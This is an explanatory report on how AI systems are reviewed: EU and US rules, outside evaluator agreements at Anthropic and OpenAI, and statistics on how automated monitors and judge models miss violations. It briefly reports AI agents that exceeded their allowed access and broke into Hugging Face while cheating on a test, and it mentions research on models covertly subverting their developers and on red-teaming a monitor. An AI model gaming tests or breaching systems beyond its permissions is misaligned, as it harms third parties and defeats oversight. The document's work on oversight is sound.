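Even so, a causal effect is plausible, and Purolea shows how it could happen. TechRadar's *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*, a column by Enhesa's chief executive, describes the same kind of failure, in which an AI system identifies the main law correctly but misses an amendment or a separate rule that also applies. Asking the model whether its answer is complete may turn up another rule, but the user still can't tell when to stop asking.

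The column also gives a reason to doubt that review makes a threefold difference. It argues that reviewers approve an almost-right answer because everything in it is correct and the mistake is an omission. If so, reading the AI's output carefully would prevent few of the most expensive mistakes. A reviewer would need to check the output against a separate list of the applicable rules to find what it left out.

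A company could test both kinds of review without waiting for fines. It could randomly assign each piece of AI-generated guidance to no review, to a reviewer who reads only the output, or to a reviewer who also has an independent list of rules. Experts who did not know how each piece had been reviewed would then count the remaining errors. Random assignment would keep the company from mistaking differences in staffing for an effect of review.

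## What laws, standards and evaluator agreements require

The FDA responded to Purolea's errors by requiring human clearance of AI output, and the AICPA responded to copied audit reports by telling peer reviewers to compare reports. Rules written specifically for AI also specify who may produce evidence about a system, who must review it and who may publish a disagreement. Most let the developer produce the evidence with whatever tools it chooses.

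### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

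A provider might try to satisfy that last requirement with a warning in the manual, but a warning did not stop participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment from following a biased AI. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it does require two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

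All of this concerns people who oversee a system in use, not people who review its test results. For testing, the Act requires metrics and thresholds set in advance, and logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Software may write the test cases and grade the answers as long as someone signs, but a signature is poor evidence that the person checked anything.

### Self-assessment and assessment by an outside body

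A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the EU AI Act's requirements before selling it. Under Annex VI, the provider does this alone. It confirms that its quality management system follows the Act, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

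Under Annex VII, a notified body (an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments) examines the quality management system and the documentation. It can demand more evidence, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can inspect the training and test data where necessary and, as a last resort, the trained model.

Providers assess their own systems for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. The main exception is biometrics, where providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official standards, and must otherwise use a notified body. AI built into products such as machinery or medical devices goes through the assessment the relevant product law already requires, which often involves an outside body.

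Under the EU AI Act, a hospital chatbot that only handles requests for records might not be high-risk. One that sorted emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk, and its supplier could assess it internally under Annex VI unless it also needed outside assessment as a medical device. Annex VI would not stop the supplier from having the chatbot's own model write and grade the tests, which an accountant would recognise as a self-review threat.

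Annex VII requires the provider and its assessor to be separate organisations, but does not necessarily require them to use different tools. A notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and it cannot have helped to design the system. However, the Act lets it use a system it has assessed when its own operations require that. Legislators probably had ordinary office use in mind, but the wording does not clearly rule out using the system in an assessment.

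If a notified body finds that a system does not meet the requirements, it must refuse the certificate, give the provider detailed reasons and inform the authorities. This finding therefore has legal force, though it may never be published.

Few providers have had to follow either route yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on the Digital Omnibus, an amending package that moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Delays in writing the official standards were a main reason for the postponement.

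### External evaluators in the EU code of practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable ones have had to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. According to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that the EU's code of practice sets out when independent assessments are required. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it to show compliance with the Act accept more specific commitments.

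Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to have qualified external evaluators test a model for each serious risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the external tests for a risk if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already passed assessment, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

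The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The company must give them enough access and time, and may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission. This restriction protects the value of new tests, because a company that stores the questions can train its models on them.

The code suggests 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. KPBS reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, received four, and had to reduce the scope of its work. This doesn't prove a breach of the code, because the 20 days are only a guide and other evaluators may have had longer. But an evaluator with four days has little time to read transcripts and will probably have to rely more on automated grading.

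The developer reports its results to the EU's AI Office. It must include or link to the available reports by outside evaluators, as far as any confidentiality agreement allows, and must leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. If it used no outside evaluator, it must explain why. An evaluator's dissent can therefore reach the regulator, unless the evaluator has already signed away the right to share it.

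### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

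The AI accord described in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has four layers. A company monitors its models with internal controls, and an internal team then checks that those controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A committee of independent board members receives all of their reports.

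Testing against a company's stated intentions is narrower than asking whether a model is safe to release. A monitor could work exactly as designed and still miss a kind of fault its designers had not considered, and an evaluator who tested only against those intentions would pass it. The accord also leaves open who chooses the evaluator and how. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no testing method. None of the four layers gives the evaluator a right to publish, so a dissenting report could go no further than the company's own board.

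### California's rules and the FRONTIER Act

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to state to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. The law does not require them to hire outside evaluators, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved.

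The state's privacy regulations have a more useful rule about evidence. They require yearly cybersecurity audits of some businesses, and the largest businesses' first reports are due in April 2028. The auditor may be an employee but cannot have built or run the security programme being audited. The auditor must base findings mainly on documents, tests and interviews that the auditor considers appropriate, not on management's assertions. These audits cover the security of personal data, not the behaviour of AI models, but applied to AI audits, the same rule would prevent an auditor from relying mainly on a developer's summary of its own tests.

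In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills. CNBC (2026) reports that one establishes a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed such organisations in 2025. Under its plan, the government would license them to test whether companies meet set safety criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills.

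The federal FRONTIER Act would also rely on these organisations. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026 with drafting help from Fathom, and it was still a bill in October. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing lets the government punish this, but verifiers still have an incentive to rubber-stamp if the companies they assess choose and pay them.

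### Anthropic's evaluators

Few legal duties are in force, so the most detailed terms on outside review come from contracts. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access inside an AI company similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic named its first partner six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will do the work, which includes attacking models to find faults, testing safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

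METR's agreement with Anthropic has the strongest terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has given six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

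Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong reason. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects secrets but limits how many colleagues can check the team's conclusions.

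Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier while it reviews the section of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Readers told that an "independent evaluator" reviewed a model therefore need to know the evaluator's tier, because they can infer very little from the silence of one that needs approval to publish.

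### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These assignments are much narrower than METR's role at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes six weeks of on-site work to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. This work is still valuable because it examines the tests themselves, which outsiders can't do from the scores alone.

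| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Similar to internal risk assessors | No veto, narrow redactions that METR may question |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | More limited than METR's in October | More limited than METR's in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developer's intentions and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, selected models, records and staff | Two reports, with limits on what staff say |
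| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model during training, transcripts and monitoring records | After redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, test results and staff | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded with their own analysis software | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

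OpenAI's assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who thinks that only two of the four assessors can talk to employees. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

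Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors may investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the access limits it describes come largely from the announcements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The post points out that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Anthropic gave such checks as one of the purposes of embedded evaluation.

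The usefulness of the access an agreement gives evaluators also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle it. The dispute could discourage other staff from speaking to evaluators, whichever account is true.

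### Payment and other conflicts of interest

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the company as saying that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. The conditions are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the evaluators' findings.

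Direct payment alone does not break these conditions, but the ban on other business is a problem for Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. An evaluator who would lose sales by publishing bad news has a reason to soften it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but the joint business gives it an interest in Anthropic's success.

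METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and that its privileged access and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told KPBS that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Avoiding every personal tie could therefore mean hiring people who know too little to find the faults.

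Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. At 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, each large company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, close to what large US companies pay for financial audits. An assessor that upset one company would then keep its income. The fund would need a board that the companies do not control, or they could still put pressure on assessors by influencing which ones are chosen. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run the fund and would rotate assessors between companies.

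### Publishing a disagreement

Outside reviewers have already used their right to disagree. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. This is different from finding that the risk was high, because a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what it had objected to before Anthropic responded.

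The terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI would make some disagreements harder to publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo has no access to the relevant logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

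Some of these limits are defensible. Publishing the details of a weak safeguard can help attackers. An engineer may be mistaken, so requiring confirmation protects readers from rumours. But that requirement also gives the company a say over evidence against it. The right to report a refusal is therefore an important protection, because it at least lets readers know that something is missing.

### Independent evaluators with dependent tools

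These evaluator agreements deal at length with money, access and publication. An evaluator can meet strict conditions on all three and still use the developer's model as a judge. When Mythos 5 judges Mythos 5.1, it tends to miss the same kinds of faults whether Anthropic or METR runs it. An evaluator that reruns the developer's judge on the same transcripts will therefore miss most of the faults the judge missed the first time, however independent the evaluator is under its contract.

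Outside evaluators already rely heavily on AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in all. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents they used had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

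METR also states that AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. This makes it cheap for METR to judge a company's products with that company's own model, though it doesn't show that METR has done so. Confidentiality may also encourage the practice. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture for fear of leaks, so it would probably be reluctant to let evaluators send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor's system for grading.

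An outside evaluation can still be useful when it uses the developer's model. Evaluators can write scenarios that the developer never thought of, read raw transcripts and test the judge with planted faults. They can also look for ways past a monitor, which does not require accepting its verdicts. METR lists a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

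Using a rival company's model as the grader may not fully solve the problem either, since Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they improve. Contracts could instead require evaluators to disclose which model graded each result and how often it agreed with people on a random sample. Neither the open letter's minimum conditions nor the four layers of the White House accord cover this.

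### Cheap compliance or stronger assurance

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier suggest that legislators could pass a law now and have its duties take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance. They expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply, such as drafting reports and running required tests. Rules that come too early can slow useful work and favour large companies, which can afford compliance staff, but rules that come too late allow preventable harm.

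This approach is attractive because AI progress, which increases the need for regulation, would also reduce its cost. Small companies would face lower barriers, and legislators would not have to guess the right date. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that regulation would still have costs after automation, and they do not suggest that every rule should wait.

If a legal duty starts only once automated compliance is cheap, AI could gain a dangerous ability before the duty applies. It would also be difficult to decide when that condition has been met. Purolea's AI agents produced manufacturing documents cheaply, but the company did not comply with the law. Before the duty took effect, someone would have to compare the automated output with the law's requirements, using reference labels from outside the system. If AI companies' own tests determined when the duty started, that decision would rest on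 circular evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) starts from what outsiders need in order to trust a developer's claims, and proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The first is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the fourth is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second, with deeper access and more attention to how the company is run, as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If audits stated their level, readers could tell how much each could have found. They could also distinguish Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI from METR's continuing access at Anthropic, which now share one label.

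The approach needs many more skilled auditors than exist. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and KPBS quotes an estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. High levels of assurance would also be expensive, and an early mandate could lead to rushed, superficial audits, which it was meant to replace.

A law could combine the two proposals by requiring basic outside assurance from the largest developers immediately and delaying detailed reporting by smaller companies until software can handle it. The harder disagreement is over what counts as the cost of compliance. Suppose a report costs $50,000 to produce and $20,000 for experts to check. If AI cuts the cost of production to $500, the total falls from $70,000 to $20,500. A duty that takes effect when compliance costs less than $10,000 would then begin at once if the law counted only production,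 but would have to wait until checking also became much cheaper if the law counted both.

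## Weighing continuous automated assessment against periodic human audits

The time that checking takes depends largely on how an organisation divides the work between software that runs continuously and people who audit periodically. Suppose the company that supplies the hospital's chatbot serves many hospitals, and the chatbot handles a million sessions a year. An automated monitor can grade every session within seconds. An audit team that spends ten minutes on each transcript needs about 83 hours to read 500, and if it visits once a year, the average violation is six months old when the team arrives.

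The audit team can, however, ask whether the monitor measures the right thing. If its designers treated any caller who knows the patient's birthday as verified, an auditor who reads such a call alongside the privacy rule can see the error. The auditor can also ask whether some hospitals' sessions never reach the monitor. More data from the monitor would not answer either question.

### Continuous auditing in accounting

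Accountants faced the same choice decades ago. Auditing by hand took so much labour that companies usually did it once a year. In 1989 AT&T Bell Laboratories began to check AT&T's billing data continuously, using a system that Vasarhelyi and Halper described in 1991. The system compared measurements from the data with expected values and raised an alarm when they differed too much.

Later systems distinguished checks on data from checks on controls. A data check might test whether each invoice matches an order, and a control check whether the software still requires a manager's approval for large payments. Either can pass while the other fails. For example, every payment in a month may be correct even though anyone could have made one without approval. Similarly, a month without disclosures doesn't prove that the chatbot's identity check works.

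Badly designed continuous auditing systems produced hundreds or thousands of false alarms, and companies that had used the method successfully advised others to start with a few tests in the riskiest areas. In 2003 Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi proposed a read-only log of the auditors' actions, controlled by a third party, to keep both auditors and managers from secretly tampering with the checks. A supplier lacks this protection if its chatbot can write to its own logs.

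### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, is trying to replace much of its paperwork with continuous checks. The older route required a provider to assemble hundreds or thousands of pages, hire an outside assessor and find a government agency to sponsor it (FedTech, *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?*, 2026). On the new route, called 20x, the provider shows that its security achieves certain outcomes, the Key Security Indicators. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. The provider chooses how to measure this, and FedRAMP sets few specific numbers.

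When planning the first pilot, FedRAMP asserted that automated checks could continuously perform most of the security assessment of a simple cloud service. The pilot rules in *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to recheck their machines and software at least every seven days (three days under the stricter version) and everything else, such as staff procedures, every three months.

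FedRAMP still requires a yearly audit alongside automated checks. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), part of a set of rules launched in June, requires an independent assessor to examine every indicator at least once a year for all but the entry-level class of certification. Providers on the older, less automated route must have only some controls examined every year and may spread the rest over three years.

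FedRAMP now tells assessors to test the process that produces each result, from the source data through the code and thresholds to the final report, as well as the security it reports on. It warns that a passing result on a dashboard can hide missing accounts, an incomplete inventory or a manual step that nobody performed. For example, a program that checks whether every listed server has the latest updates will still show a pass if someone forgot to list a server. A failing result may mean that the check works and has found a real weakness. The pilot rules also bar assessors from relying on screenshots, except to judge the process that produces them.

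FedRAMP 20x is still new. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity had just earned the first Class C certification that fully meets the new rules. Class C is close to the old "moderate" level. Seven products held the entry-level Class A, 26 held Class B or C certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 more had started the process. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026) reports that a pilot for Class D, the highest level, should begin by the end of March.

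Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, said in May that the first pilot had proved the concept could work. The pilot showed that providers can report on their security in near real time, but a pilot of this kind doesn't measure how many weaknesses the checks miss. Many of these checks compare a setting with a fixed value, which is easier than judging a conversation. A language model used as a monitor will make more mistakes, so its users need to know its error rates.

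### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, similarly divides tests into scalable evaluations and deep dives. A scalable evaluation is an automated test whose score is a proxy for a dangerous ability. A model that reaches a threshold set in advance may have that ability. A deep dive is a slower investigation that checks what the automated scores suggest, for instance through attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside assessments. OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with frequent model releases, and deep dives to confirm that those tests measured what they were supposed to.

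If a company ran deep dives only on high-scoring models, it would not find dangerous abilities that its automated tests had missed. It could look for these by occasionally running a deep dive on a model that the tests had rated as safe.

### A year of monitoring in numbers

Suppose 0.2% of the chatbot's million sessions contain a disclosure that breaks the privacy rule, and the monitor flags 80% of those sessions and 1% of the rest.

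| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Sound sessions | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| All sessions | 11,580 | 988,420 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 14% of the flags are real, because sound sessions outnumber violations by almost 500 to 1. The monitor is still very useful. It raises about 32 flags a day. One person could read them in a little over five hours and would find four or five real disclosures on average. To find that many by reading sessions at random, staff would have to read about 2,200 a day.

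The 400 missed violations are much harder to find, since only one unflagged session in about 2,500 contains one. If the yearly audit reads 500 unflagged sessions at random, its chance of seeing at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 400/988,420)^500

or about 18%. The audit will therefore probably come back clean, even though 400 violations are there to find.

If 0.6% of unflagged sessions contained a violation, an audit of 500 would find none only about 5% of the time, so a clean result lets the auditors be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.6%. But 0.6% of the unflagged sessions is more than 5,900 sessions, almost 15 times the number that actually contain a violation. For a 95% chance of finding even one violation, the team would have to read about 7,400 sessions, which would take more than 1,200 hours.

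The same small audit is far better at revealing a common blind spot. If the birthday mistake let disclosures through in 1% of sessions, a random audit of 500 sessions would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one, provided the auditors did not share the mistake.

### Correcting the monitor's count

The monitor flags 1.158% of sessions, nearly six times the true rate of violations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing evaluation systems either treat a judge model's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes. An older remedy comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to estimate the frequency of a disease from an imperfect screening test:

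true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The formula follows from the fact that flags come either from violations that the monitor detects or from sound sessions that it wrongly flags:

apparent rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction. In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01158 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00158 / 0.79 = 0.2%.

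The correction works perfectly here because the example supplies the exact error rates. When violations are rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can ruin the estimate. If the company believed that this rate was 1.1% instead of 1%, it would estimate a violation rate of 0.07% and miss almost two thirds of the violations. If it believed the false-alarm rate was 1.2%, the formula would give a negative number. Mistakes in the detection rate matter much less, and a company that put it at 70% instead of 80% would estimate a violation rate of 0.23%.

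To measure the monitor's false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to read about 38,000 sessions without violations. They could measure the violation rate itself to the same precision, without a monitor, by reading a random sample of about 7,700 sessions.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method doesn't require anyone to estimate the monitor's error rates separately. People label a random sample of sessions that the monitor has also graded, with 1 for a violation and 0 for a sound session, and use the differences to correct the monitor's average:

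estimate = automated average + average of (human label − machine label) on the audited sample

Suppose people read 10,000 random sessions and find 20 violations, while the monitor flagged 116 sessions in the same sample. The human rate is 0.96 percentage points lower than the monitor's. Subtracting this difference from the monitor's overall rate of 1.158% gives an estimate of 0.198%, very close to the true rate.

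Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that confidence intervals built this way are valid whatever model supplies the predictions. They note that the formula for an average comes from survey research, where it is called the difference estimator. In its basic form, the method requires that the audited sessions come from the same population as the rest and that the model was not trained on the labels used to correct it.

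A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. Its width depends mostly on how much the human and machine verdicts differ from one session to the next, and this monitor raises five times as many false alarms as there are violations. With 10,000 labels, the basic method has a margin of error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.09 if the company ignored the monitor and used only the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) reports that the original method can do worse than the labels alone, and adjusts how heavily the estimate relies on the predictions. The best weight for this monitor is only about 14%, which reduces the margin to just over 0.08 points.

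### How many human labels a judge model can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain why the gain is so small. They proved that, when people label a random sample, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge is right no more often than the model it is judging, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it supplies.

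The monitor in the example meets this condition, although its accuracy sounds excellent. It classifies 98.96% of sessions correctly, but the chatbot follows the rule in 99.8% of them. ρ² is only 0.11, so 1,000 human labels with the monitor's help are about as informative as 1,120 without it.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the limit on a test of general knowledge and a set of chatbot comparisons. Savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and were often far below that. The models tested are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it judges, not on how advanced either is.

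They also show how a judge can rank models better than itself in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two newer models answer those 80 correctly, and one also gets 10 more right while the other gets 15 more. When the judge's answers serve as the answer key, a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. The model with 95 correct answers therefore scores 85, and the one with 90 scores 90.

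The limit of two does not hold when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. One of these exceptions might apply to the chatbot's supplier if the monitor could see whether the database had matched the caller's PIN, because the monitor would then have to judge much less from the conversation.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. It compared how many human labels it takes to audit a model directly with how many it takes to measure a judge model's error rates and then correct its count. Eight models each judged the other seven, making 56 pairs on each of two multiple-choice benchmarks. On the text benchmark, using the judge saved human labels in only 6 of the 56, and in the best of those, direct auditing took 1.45 times as many labels as using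 the judge did. On the benchmark with images, it saved none in any pair.

High accuracy was again misleading when Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers. The judge was 84% accurate, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that approved every answer would have been almost as accurate. Choi and colleagues also left out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge on, so in practice judges would probably save even less effort. They simulated the human audits from known answer keys, and results could differ for open-ended compliance work.

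### Choosing which sessions people read

Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes that the sessions people label are chosen at random. Auditors can do better by reading flagged sessions at a much higher rate than unflagged ones and weighting the results to match the whole population. The table compares the methods for an audit of 10,000 sessions, which would take one person most of a year.

| Method | 95% margin of error around 0.2% |
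|---|---|
| Correct the monitor's count, using error rates measured on separate labelled sessions | ±0.25 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±0.20 points |
| Random sample, without the monitor | ±0.09 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±0.08 points |
| Read about 1,700 flagged and 8,300 unflagged sessions | ±0.05 points |

These margins are calculations for the invented example, not experimental results, and they assume that human readers make no mistakes. When violations are rare, even a low error rate can distort the count. A reader who wrongly marked one sound session in 500 as a violation would count about twice as many violations as there are.

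Few companies will read 10,000 sessions, but planted test cases can replace much of that work. Suppose the audit team reads a random 500 of the flagged sessions. About 69 will be real violations, which implies that about 1,600 of all the flags are real, give or take 350. The team also inserts 200 made-up disclosures into the monitor's queue, and the monitor catches 160, a detection rate of 80%, give or take about 6 points. Dividing 1,600 by 0.8 gives 2,000 violations, with a margin of about 460, or 0.05 percentage points. That margin matches the best method's in the table, with a twentieth of the reading. The team would have to read about 100,000 random sessions to find 200 natural violations.

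The saving depends on the monitor catching natural violations as often as planted ones, which earlier experiments give reason to doubt. If it caught 80% of the planted disclosures but only 40% of the natural ones, the 1,600 real flags would imply 4,000 violations instead of 2,000. An auditor who read 500 random unflagged sessions would then have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the 2,400 missed violations. The random audit, which seemed weak earlier, is therefore a reasonable way to check whether the catch rate on planted cases holds for natural ones.

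Risk-based sampling can improve the odds of finding missed violations. Suppose that calls in which the caller first failed an identity check make up 5% of the unflagged sessions but contain half of the missed violations. Reading 500 of these calls gives an 87% chance of finding at least one, compared with 18% for 500 random sessions. But a team that read only these calls would learn nothing about the other 95% of sessions, which contain another 200 missed violations. Reading 400 risky calls and 100 random sessions keeps the chance of finding at least one at about 80% and gives some protection if the team has misjudged where the risk lies.

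Choi and colleagues tested one version of this idea, using a model's stated confidence to sort its answers into groups. Models were often overconfident, but this did not bias the estimates because the people checking the answers chose them at random within each group. With 200 labels, an ordinary random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Sorting by confidence reduced this to 2.5 points when larger groups got more labels, but raised it to 4.6 when each group got the same number.

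### Measuring the monitor again after a change

All these methods rely on the monitor's error rates staying the same, but an update to the chatbot can change them. Suppose an update makes the chatbot disclose records more subtly. Violations still occur in 0.2% of sessions, but the monitor now catches 40% of them instead of 80%. It raises 10,780 flags a year, and applying the correction formula with the old error rates gives a violation rate of 0.1%. The company would report that violations had halved, although their rate had not changed.

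An update can also make the chatbot's overall violation rate appear to rise when it hasn't. If a new writing style raised the monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.4%, the estimate from the same formula would rise from 0.2% to about 0.7%.

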